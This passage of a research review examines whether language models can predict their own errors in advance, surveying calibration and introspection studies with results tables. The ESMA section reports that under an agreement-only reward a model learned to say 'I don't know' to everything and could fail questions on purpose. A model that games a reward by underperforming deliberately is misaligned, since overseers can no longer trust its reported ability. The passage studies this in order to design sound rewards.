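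Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that reason before answering got more of the questions right than models that don't, but they were no better at ordering pairs, averaging 68.3% compared with 68.7%.

This is weak evidence about whether a model can foresee its errors. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so in roughly three quarters of pairs both answers would have been right and their order would have depended only on length. Ezra and colleagues also didn't test whether one model could rank the questions equally well for another.

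In another of their tests, models predicted which words they would list when asked for five associations with a given word. Judging how hard a question is in general helps less with this task. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.

### Changing what the model knows

A question that is hard for a model can become easy after its developers train it on the answer. Someone who judged only the question would make the same prediction before and after that training. Fu and colleagues trained seven open models on trivia answers and measured how well the models could predict their own success before and after. As in their mathematics test, they asked each model whether it could answer correctly and used the probability of "Yes" as its prediction. They then separately trained the models to make this judgement, based on whether the models' own answers were right.

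| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fact training | AUROC before | AUROC after fact training | AUROC after judgement training too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
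| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Fact training raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered AUROC in six. Judgement training then raised AUROC above its original level in all seven, and the models kept most of their gains in accuracy. (In a separate test, two older Llama 2 models stayed at 0.50 after either kind of training.)

These scores come from questions that weren't in the training set, so the additional right answers can't simply come from facts the models had just learned. Training may have changed how the models answered. The table therefore shows that fact training can damage advance reports, but not whether the reports failed to reflect new knowledge.

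A second experiment gives better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 questions, using the model's own replies with only the wrong answers corrected, and also tested it on those same questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 68% to 97%, but the published error rates imply that the share of questions for which it said it knew the answer fell from about 81% to 68%.

A model that judged only the questions would have kept saying yes about as often as before, so training must also have disturbed the reports. Ordinary fact training shifted them the other way, making the model say yes to almost everything. The reports didn't reliably follow what the model had learned in either case.

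Fu and colleagues also changed 200 facts with MEMIT, a method that edits a network's weights directly. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while accuracy on other questions barely changed. Afterwards, the AUROC on the edited facts was 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few questions. The model's confidence apparently didn't distinguish the edits that had worked from those that hadn't.

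To make Qwen2.5 7B's judgement depend on what the model knew, they trained it on the same questions at successive stages of fact training, so that the correct reply to a question could change from no to yes. This raised AUROC on the training questions from 0.58 to 0.80. In another test, they added new facts in three rounds. The AUROC of a judgement trained only after the first round fell from 0.80 to 0.75, while that of one retrained each round stayed at about 0.80. The older judgement was still fairly good, perhaps because much of what it had learned was which questions are hard in general. But its reply was now yes for 75% of the questions the model got wrong, up from 46%.

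### What moves the judgement

Text placed before the question also affected the trained judgement. Fu and colleagues tested this with 1,460 questions, after removing any added text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average probability of "Yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| True related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
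| False related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

False sentences about the subject raised the model's confidence more than true ones did, even though they slightly lowered its accuracy. Unrelated words made it much less confident without making its answers worse. The model's confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how much relevant material is in its context, whether or not that material helps.

Another result suggests that the judgement reflects something about the model. Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 samples. The average probability of "Yes" was 0.41 when its wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same, though only 31 questions were in the second group. Since all the answers were wrong, this difference reflects how consistent they were rather than whether they were correct. Someone who saw only the questions might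 still have predicted some of this, because certain questions lead everyone to make the same mistake.

Fu and colleagues also looked for the layers where the judgement forms. They damaged the subject of a question, then restored its original hidden states one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the yes-or-no judgement recovered the most when they restored a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research by others had placed factual recall about one third of the way through. In the 7B model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings of the question, including versions that replaced yes and no with numbers or letters.

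This suggests that recalling a fact and judging whether one can answer are partly separate processes, which would help explain why training can improve one and damage the other. It doesn't show whether the late layers base that judgement on what the earlier layers retrieved or on how hard the question looks. A late peak is also unsurprising for a one-word reply, since the model has to select that word shortly before producing it.

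### Acting on confidence without stating it

Models are trained on human text about being sure or unsure, and may imitate it when asked for their confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by adapting a method from research on animals, which can skip a difficult trial but can't describe their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model is first shown how often a teammate was right on other questions. It is then given a question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers.

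A model could succeed by delegating every question that looks hard, so Ackerman corrected for signs of difficulty. These included the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that revealed token probabilities, Ackerman also corrected for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then measured the correlation that remained between delegating a question and having got it wrong in an earlier test, after removing what these signs explain (the partial correlation).

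Many of the models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, showed a real but weak effect. The highest partial correlation between a model's earlier errors and what it delegated was 0.3. Using the spread of its earlier answer probabilities instead of its errors raised the correlation to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Signs that a question was difficult often predicted delegation at least as well, and models sometimes misread those signs. For example, several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

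Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Other models may have had a usable signal and not used it. OpenAI's models in particular tended not to delegate.

Models could still succeed in a variation where they gave their decision as only a single token, which is very close to an advance T or F. But Ackerman's corrections can't cover every way a question might look hard, and the study didn't check whether one model's errors also predicted another model's delegation.

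Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it would answer. The model sees a question it answered earlier and learns that its answer was wrong, but doesn't see that answer. To do well, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random. But a model could also assume that its earlier answer was the most plausible option and pick the next most plausible one, which an outsider could do too.

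### Whether this counts as introspection

Comşa and Shanahan require a causal link between a state and a report of it. A T or F based only on the difficulty of the question lacks that link, because the answer would stay the same if the model's uncertainty changed and the question didn't. It might still count as a report of familiarity, which is an internal state even if most other models share it.

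*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes a stricter definition of introspection than Comşa and Shanahan's. It compares their definition to letting someone read a thermometer that was used on them while they slept. They could correctly report a fever, and the fever would have caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. The paper therefore requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Comparing a model's letters with those of a second model of similar size is a fairly direct test of this, since each needs only one forward pass.

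The paper applied this standard to reports of sampling temperature. Four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always described their temperature as high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

The stricter definition matches the usual idea of self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel in themselves but can only infer in others. But Comşa and Shanahan point out that some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people's access to their own minds is so special, and argue that people often interpret themselves much as they interpret others. If so, a model that predicted its errors by reasoning about what similar systems tend to get wrong would be doing something people also do.

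*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds two conditions. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, and the model must represent that it is in that state instead of turning the state directly into words. An advance letter meets the first condition if the model writes nothing before it. The second is much harder to check, because uncertainty could make F more likely without the model representing that it is uncertain.

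### When judging the question is enough

A letter based only on a question's difficulty may be good enough for a user who just wants a warning before a wrong answer. The models that Ashuach and colleagues tested agreed on about 80% of factual questions, so general difficulty should be a reasonable guide to most of their errors.

A confidence rating based only on how hard the question looks will mislead the user when the model's knowledge differs from what the question suggests. A model may lack a well-known fact because it became known only after training ended, or it may know an obscure one because a company trained it on internal documents. Such a rating also can't show which of two models to ask, since the question's apparent difficulty is the same for both. And if the rating contains nothing specific to the model, a small classifier that reads the question could provide the same warning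 with less computation.

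## Training a model to report in advance

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for predicting whether its answers will be right. Developers can train this skill directly by having the model answer many questions, grading the answers, and rewarding confidence reports that match the grades.

### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to report in advance. They distinguished P(True), a model's estimate that a proposed answer is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", its estimate that it can answer a question before proposing an answer. To measure P(True), they showed the model a question and one of its own answers and had it choose between "True" and "False". This takes no special training, but P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

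P(IK) did need training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". With $s$ for the share of right answers and $p$ for the prediction, the training minimised

$$-\,s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = s$. P(IK) therefore learned to match the success rate, here two thirds.

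An extra output layer computed this number from the hidden state at the end of the question, so the model didn't write it as text. Training adjusted the rest of the network too. In early experiments, Kadavath and colleagues also had the model write a percentage, but they saw no major gains and dropped the idea. Their results therefore show what a network can learn to estimate, but a written T or F might do worse.

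The next table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. The researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. This removes much of the randomness of scoring a single answer, so these AUROCs aren't directly comparable with those for individual answers.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
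|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Calibration often failed to carry over from trivia to other tasks, while discrimination carried over to all of them, though only weakly to stories. On stories, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and the Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. On arithmetic, the model ranked the questions very well but was badly calibrated until it had trained on arithmetic. On GSM8K, which was never in the training data, the model went from underconfident to overconfident after the broader training.

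P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Correct hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

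### Confidence in words

In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a number or word after answering an arithmetic question. The training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, regardless of whether the particular answer was right. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 could therefore have learned to match the labels from the question alone, even though the input also included its answer.

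The researchers trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These questions were much easier for GPT-3. Its median accuracy across question types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. Its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.22) than a constant estimate fitted to the training questions (0.34). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored no better than the constant.

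The words used for the confidence levels hardly mattered. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "lowest", "low" and so on. Training can presumably attach meanings to T and F in the same way.

### What the report should match

An advance report should match the success rate, but a developer could also train it on the grade of the one answer that follows. Suppose the model reports $p$ on a question with success rate $s$, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average squared error is

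$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] = (p-s)^2 + s(1-s).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the error is lowest at $p = s$, just as it would be if the developer used the success rate itself. Single grades are noisier than the success rate, because an overconfident report gets a low error whenever the answer happens to be right.

The choice matters more for a report made after the answer, because training that report on the success rate would teach the model to report the same confidence in its right and wrong answers to a question.

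*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains a model to report, partway through its reasoning, the probability it gives to the tokens of a trial answer. This method needs no answer key, but a model that always says "red" about the bull would learn to report high confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards confidence according to how an answer ranks against recent answers to other questions, rather than setting a fixed target for each question.

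### Rewarding an early and a late report

CALIBER, which Finlay and colleagues at Cohere published in June 2026, trains a model to give a percentage before it starts reasoning and another after its answer. For each question, the model writes several complete responses. The early report earns more the closer it is to the share of those responses that were right, $\hat p$, and the late report earns more the closer it is to the grade of its own answer, $c$:

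$$R_{\text{early}} = 1 - (p_{\text{early}} - \hat p)^2, \qquad R_{\text{late}} = 1 - (p_{\text{late}} - c)^2.$$

A response also earns one point for a right answer and one for following the format. If 6 of 8 responses are right, $\hat p$ is 0.75, and four of them might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Early report | Late report | Early reward | Late reward | Total with answer and format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
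| Right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3.95 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 2.19 |

An early report that is too high by 0.20 lowers the reward by only 0.04 points, while a wrong answer lowers it by a full point and a confident late report on that answer lowers it by another 0.81. The training method, a version of the common reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, reinforces responses whose reward is above the average for the same question. If all the early reports are nearly the same, their rewards are too, and the model learns almost nothing from them. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the early reports collapsed to a handful of values, so the researchers began with a phase that rewarded only the early report and the format. This phase took 400 of the 500 training steps for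 a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 for one with 30 billion.

They trained both models on 30,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses per problem. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of methods that train only one report. The table gives results on new problems from the same collection.

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No confidence training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
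| Early report only, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Late report only, single grade | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Late report only, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Late report only, average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER, late report | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER was clearly best for the smaller model. For the larger one, its ECE was the lowest, but only slightly, and two of the simpler methods had slightly higher AUROCs. Its accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower than after training for right answers alone. On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, CALIBER also had the lowest ECE for both models, at 0.082 and 0.111.

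These are scores for CALIBER's late report, so they don't show how well it trains a model to report in advance. The published averages for the early report are much less impressive, especially for the larger model. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions.

| Questions | 7B, before right answers | 7B, before wrong answers | 30B, before right answers | 30B, before wrong answers |
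|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.936 | 0.912 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.514 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| GPQA | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.890 | 0.888 |
| SimpleQA | 0.429 | 0.372 | 0.878 | 0.876 |

On mathematics and trivia, the smaller model learned to some extent to distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The larger one reported a confidence of about 0.9 on every question, even on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% right, possibly because its first training phase was shorter. The 30B model trained on the early report alone failed in a similar way, with an AUROC of 0.508. Its ECE was low because its reported confidence was nearly constant and close to its average accuracy. The original version of that method might have done better, because it applies the confidence reward only to the tokens of the confidence report, which the simplified version doesn't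 do.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. For the 30B model, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.022 to 0.087, and both models became worse calibrated on all three other question sets. This comparison also scores only the late report, so it supports training that report on single grades but gives little evidence about the early one.

### Training the probabilities of two letters

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, use a measure much closer to P(T). Their prompt tells the model not to answer yet, but to choose A if it has enough information to answer correctly and S if it should seek more. They compute the probability of A the same way as P(T), and train it to match the success rate over ten sampled answers. The training acts on the probability directly, so it doesn't depend on chance differences among printed reports. The trained probability is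 meant to be read as the success rate itself, unlike an ordinary P(T).

Each question in the experiment appeared with different amounts of evidence. In one case, a newborn had a swollen abdomen and was vomiting bile. Given the history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in 40% of samples, but its probability of A was 0.99 before training. After training, the probability was 0.51 with the same evidence and 0.97 when the prompt included the biopsy that settled the diagnosis.

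Li and colleagues tested four models on two sets of medical cases and one set of questions that require several facts. AUROC rose by between 0.01 and 0.16 in all 12 combinations of model and test set. For Kimi K2.6, the largest of the four models, it rose from 0.69 to 0.84 on hospital admissions and from 0.75 to 0.79 on the multi-fact questions. Each test set contained several versions of each problem, but covered only 60 to 80 problems.

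### Keeping the changes that help

Park and colleagues (February 2026) trained models without calculating how each weight affects the score. Their method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy, which works by trial and error:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to all the weights of each copy.
2. Have every copy answer a batch of trivia questions and say, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answers.
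3. Score each copy on its answers and reports together.
4. Change the original model's weights by an average of the random changes, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the mean.
5. Repeat 750 times.

With $\theta$ for the weights, $\epsilon_i$ for the random change in copy $i$, $\hat F_i$ for its standardised score, $N$ for the number of copies and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

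$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

If a copy with some weight increased scores well and a copy with the same weight decreased scores badly, both results contribute to increasing that weight.

The model gets one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no agrees with the result. The table compares this score with one that counts only agreement.

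| Answer | Report | Agreement alone | Agreement and correctness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Right | No | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 | 0 |

If a model is scored only on whether its report agrees with its result, then once it has said no when asked if it is confident, it gains a point by answering wrong, even if it could have answered correctly. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to say no every time and fail every question on purpose. Under the joint score, a model that has said no gets one point whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

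Park and colleagues confirmed that this happens. When they rewarded only agreement, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. With a smaller step size the collapse was milder, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%. Rewarding only right answers barely improved self-reports, raising d′ from 0.20 to 0.24.

With the joint score, all five small models in the main experiment reached a d′ of about 1.0, roughly the same as the best untrained commercial models.

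| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |

Without further training, the three Qwen models also improved on three other sets of factual questions. On school science questions that require some reasoning, d′ rose, but only to between 0.22 and 0.53.

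GRPO produced similar gains to the evolution strategy, bringing the 1.5B model to 0.70 and the 3B model to 0.87. But methods with other goals can leave discrimination weak or damage it. One calibration method cut the 1.5B model's ECE from 0.80 to 0.08 but raised d′ only to 0.43. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24 in the version of the 1.5B model without chat training.

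### The fictional-facts control

A trained model might say yes to questions about famous subjects and no to the rest. To test this, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half the answers in FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. Accuracy on the set rose from 1% to 52%, but d′ was only 0.20. They then trained the model with ESMA on ordinary trivia, without asking it whether it knew the fictional facts. Its d′ on those facts rose to 0.65, and accuracy hardly changed.

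The model couldn't have separated these questions by real-world fame, because everything in them was invented. Its reports must have reflected something it picked up while learning the facts. That could still have been familiarity with the questions or the names in them, rather than a sense of whether it could produce the answers. A stricter test would teach the model several facts about each invented person, then ask about those facts and about others it had never seen about the same person.

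The same test with GRPO failed, because the model forgot nearly all the fictional facts before its reports improved.

### An existing signal or a new predictor

Training might connect the letter to an estimate of success that the model already computes, or it might teach the model to make a new estimate from features such as the question's topic and wording. Either would improve the scores, but the new estimate could become inaccurate when the model's knowledge changes.

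Some evidence suggests that the model already has a signal of its confidence before this training. With 50 worked examples in its prompt and its weights unchanged, GPT-3 was nearly as well calibrated as it was after training on thousands of examples. Lin and colleagues argue that 50 examples could hardly have taught it new features that work across many kinds of arithmetic. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training refined how the late layers turn such a signal into a stated confidence.

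The evidence from hidden states is weaker than it looks, because researchers find such a direction by fitting it to graded answers. The fitting may combine the topic, the fame of the subject and other features into an estimate the model never made.

Training can work even when the predictor has no access to the answering model's internal state. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates from the question and evidence, without showing it Kimi's answers. Its Brier scores were as good as or better than those of Kimi trained to predict itself. But these questions came with evidence in the prompt, and a model's access to its own state may matter more when it has to rely on memory.

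Kadavath and colleagues had compared two models on trivia, where memory does matter. The models had the same design and 12 billion parameters each, but had learned from different collections of text. On questions that only one of them got right, each had a higher P(IK) for its own successes than for the other's:

| Which model was right | P(IK) from A, on average | P(IK) from B, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
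| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

The differences are only about 0.06, so P(IK) carried some information about the particular model but probably reflected general difficulty much more. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The two models predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

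A more decisive test would reverse the order of the fictional-facts experiment, training the reports first and teaching the new facts afterwards. If the reports draw on an existing estimate, they should reflect the new facts without more training. When Fu and colleagues added facts in later rounds, a judgement trained only after the first round became less accurate and was too often yes. This suggests that the training had at least partly taught a fixed picture of which questions are hard.

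An intervention on the model's hidden states could test the same thing. Before training the model to report, the experimenter would find a direction in those states that predicts success, then remove that direction after training. If the letters become much less accurate, and removing other directions of similar size lowers their accuracy only slightly, then training has probably connected them to a signal that was already there.

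## Using the replies

Even a well-trained model will write F before some answers that would have been right, so withholding every answer that follows an F also discards some right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the answers after an F are right and how much harm an error would do.

### When to withhold an answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and withholding the answer scores zero. If a share $q$ of the answers after an F are right, giving such an answer is worth, on average,

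$$q - (1-q)\,c.$$

This is negative when $c$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$, and withholding the answer is then the better choice.

In Park and colleagues' trivia data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no for 178 of every 1,000 questions. Withholding its answers to those questions would lose 146 right answers and avoid 32 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT 5.2 answered no for 74 of every 1,000. Withholding those answers would lose 40 right ones and avoid 34 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 1.2 times the good. The table gives the total points per 1,000 questions, treating a no as an F.

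| Cost of an error | Claude, answering everything | Claude, withholding after F | GPT 5.2, answering everything | GPT 5.2, withholding after F |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 864 | 750 | 704 | 698 |
| 3 | 728 | 678 | 408 | 470 |
| 10 | 252 | 426 | −628 | −328 |
| 30 | −1,108 | −294 | −3,588 | −2,608 |

The two models had almost the same d′, but an F from Claude is a much weaker warning. Claude got 82% of its F questions right, compared with 54% for GPT 5.2.

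Where both totals for a model are negative, the user should withhold every answer and score zero. About 96% of Claude's answers after a T were right, so those answers are worth giving only if the penalty for an error is less than about 22 times the reward for a right answer. For GPT 5.2, the limit is about 7 times. The letter affects the best decision only when the penalty is between about 4.5 and 22 times the reward for Claude, or between about 1.2 and 7 times for GPT 5.2. Below that range, the user should use every answer, whatever the letter, and above it, the user should use none.

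These limits are rough. In a test of 1,000 questions, the lower limit for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7, because it depends on only 32 wrong answers. It also depends on the questions, so someone who plans to act on a model's letters needs to measure $q$ on questions like the ones they will ask.

A user who can see P(T) can set their own cutoff between T and F instead of accepting the model's. If an error loses $c$ points, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% for $c = 3$. The user can then find the P(T) at which answers to graded questions are right that often, and withhold answers that fall below it.

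### Searching or asking a stronger model

Often the alternative to answering is to search the web or ask a stronger model. A false F then does much less harm, because the user will usually still get the right answer, only later and at a higher price.

Let $a$ be the share of the F questions that the search or the stronger model gets right, and let $k$ be the cost of using it, in the same points as before. It is worth using if

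$$(a - q)(1 + c) > k.$$

The factor $1 + c$ appears because turning a wrong answer into a right one both gains a point and avoids the penalty.

Suppose that an error loses 1 point and that a search would get 95% of the F questions right. Each search would then gain Claude about 0.26 points before any deduction for the search itself, so searching is worthwhile if that deduction is less than about a quarter of the value of a right answer. Withholding Claude's answer would lose 0.64 points per question compared with giving it. For GPT 5.2, each search would gain about 0.82 points before the deduction. Claude's 178 searches would add about 23 right answers, or one for every eight searches, while GPT 5.2's 74 searches would add about 30, or one for every two or three.

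The value of $a$ has to be estimated from the F questions themselves. These may be hard for the stronger model too, so its score on ordinary questions could be far too optimistic. If it got only 80% of Claude's F questions right, using it would make the results slightly worse.

A search can also fail to find anything useful, and the model must then still choose between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that search reduces invented answers but may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word. So it makes sense to ask the model for a new letter once the search results are in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues' trained model became much more confident once it had the relevant article.

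### Confidence in long text

A single letter is a poor description of a paragraph. If a paragraph makes 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If T means that everything in the paragraph will be true, the right letter is F, even though about 19 of the 20 claims will be true on average. If T means that at most two claims will be false, the right letter is T, because the chance of that is about 92%. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has to state how many errors are acceptable. Even then, the reader can't tell from an F which claims to check.

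Claims in real text are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and date of death all wrong, and a model's early words can also lead it into later errors. When errors cluster, more paragraphs are entirely right, but those with errors contain more of them. If the claims were always all true or all false together, the paragraph would be entirely right 95% of the time.

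Asking about each claim separately is more useful, but there are no claims to ask about until the model has written the text. For a short biography, the user can instead list the questions it should answer, such as when the person was born, where they studied and what they discovered. The model gives a T or F for each question, and the user then asks for a text that covers only those with a T. This takes more requests, and the model may still add claims that the questions didn't cover.

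Alternatively, the model can write a letter before each sentence to report its confidence in that sentence. When choosing each letter, it can take account of what the earlier sentences have committed it to. The letters also become part of the text that the model continues, so there is the same risk that an F changes what comes next.

In the most thorough recent work on confidence in individual sentences, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write a confidence score after each sentence rather than before it. They rewarded scores that were faithful to the model's own uncertainty, which they estimated from how consistent its sampled responses were. The reward also depended on whether answers were correct, how well confidence matched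 accuracy, and format.

Their new idea was to have the model judge its own scoring as well. After a response, the model estimates what share of its scores were faithful. With $\hat m$ for this estimate and $m$ for the actual share, the accuracy of the judgement is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat m - m)^2.$$

If 8 of 10 scores were faithful, $Z$ is 0.99 when the model estimated 0.7 and 0.51 when it estimated 0.1. When a response is more faithful than the average response to the same question, the training multiplies its credit for faithfulness by $1 + Z$, so the model learns most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it estimated accurately.

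The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-judgement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The 63% was for Qwen3, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made slightly worse. For Llama, the improvement was 9%.

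A second model then rewrote the text to express the scores in words, with stronger or weaker hedges for different sentences. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3. Much larger models given special prompts to express their uncertainty in words scored lower, at 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5.

The scores show readers which sentences the model is least confident in, but a sentence can get a high score and still be false, as with the claim that red makes a bull charge. A sentence may also contain several claims, so one score can hide differences in confidence between them, though less than one letter per paragraph does. Because the model gives each score after writing the sentence, the results don't show how well it could have given the scores in advance.

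### Tasks with many steps

A model working as an agent may take dozens of steps to fix a fault in a program, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Asking the model beforehand whether it expects to succeed could avoid a long failed attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such reports in three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

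The simplest experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. In one prompt, the model estimated its percentage chance of solving the task, and in another it tried to solve it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that the model couldn't work through the task before predicting. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still overestimated its success rate. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except within the Claude family, where the strongest model was both less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart than the weakest.

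In the next experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each model received nine offers of work, one after another. It could decline an offer or accept it, earning $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were ones it could solve. A model that accepted everything, or declined everything, would make nothing on average, while one that predicted perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per offer. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and earlier offers and results stayed in its context.

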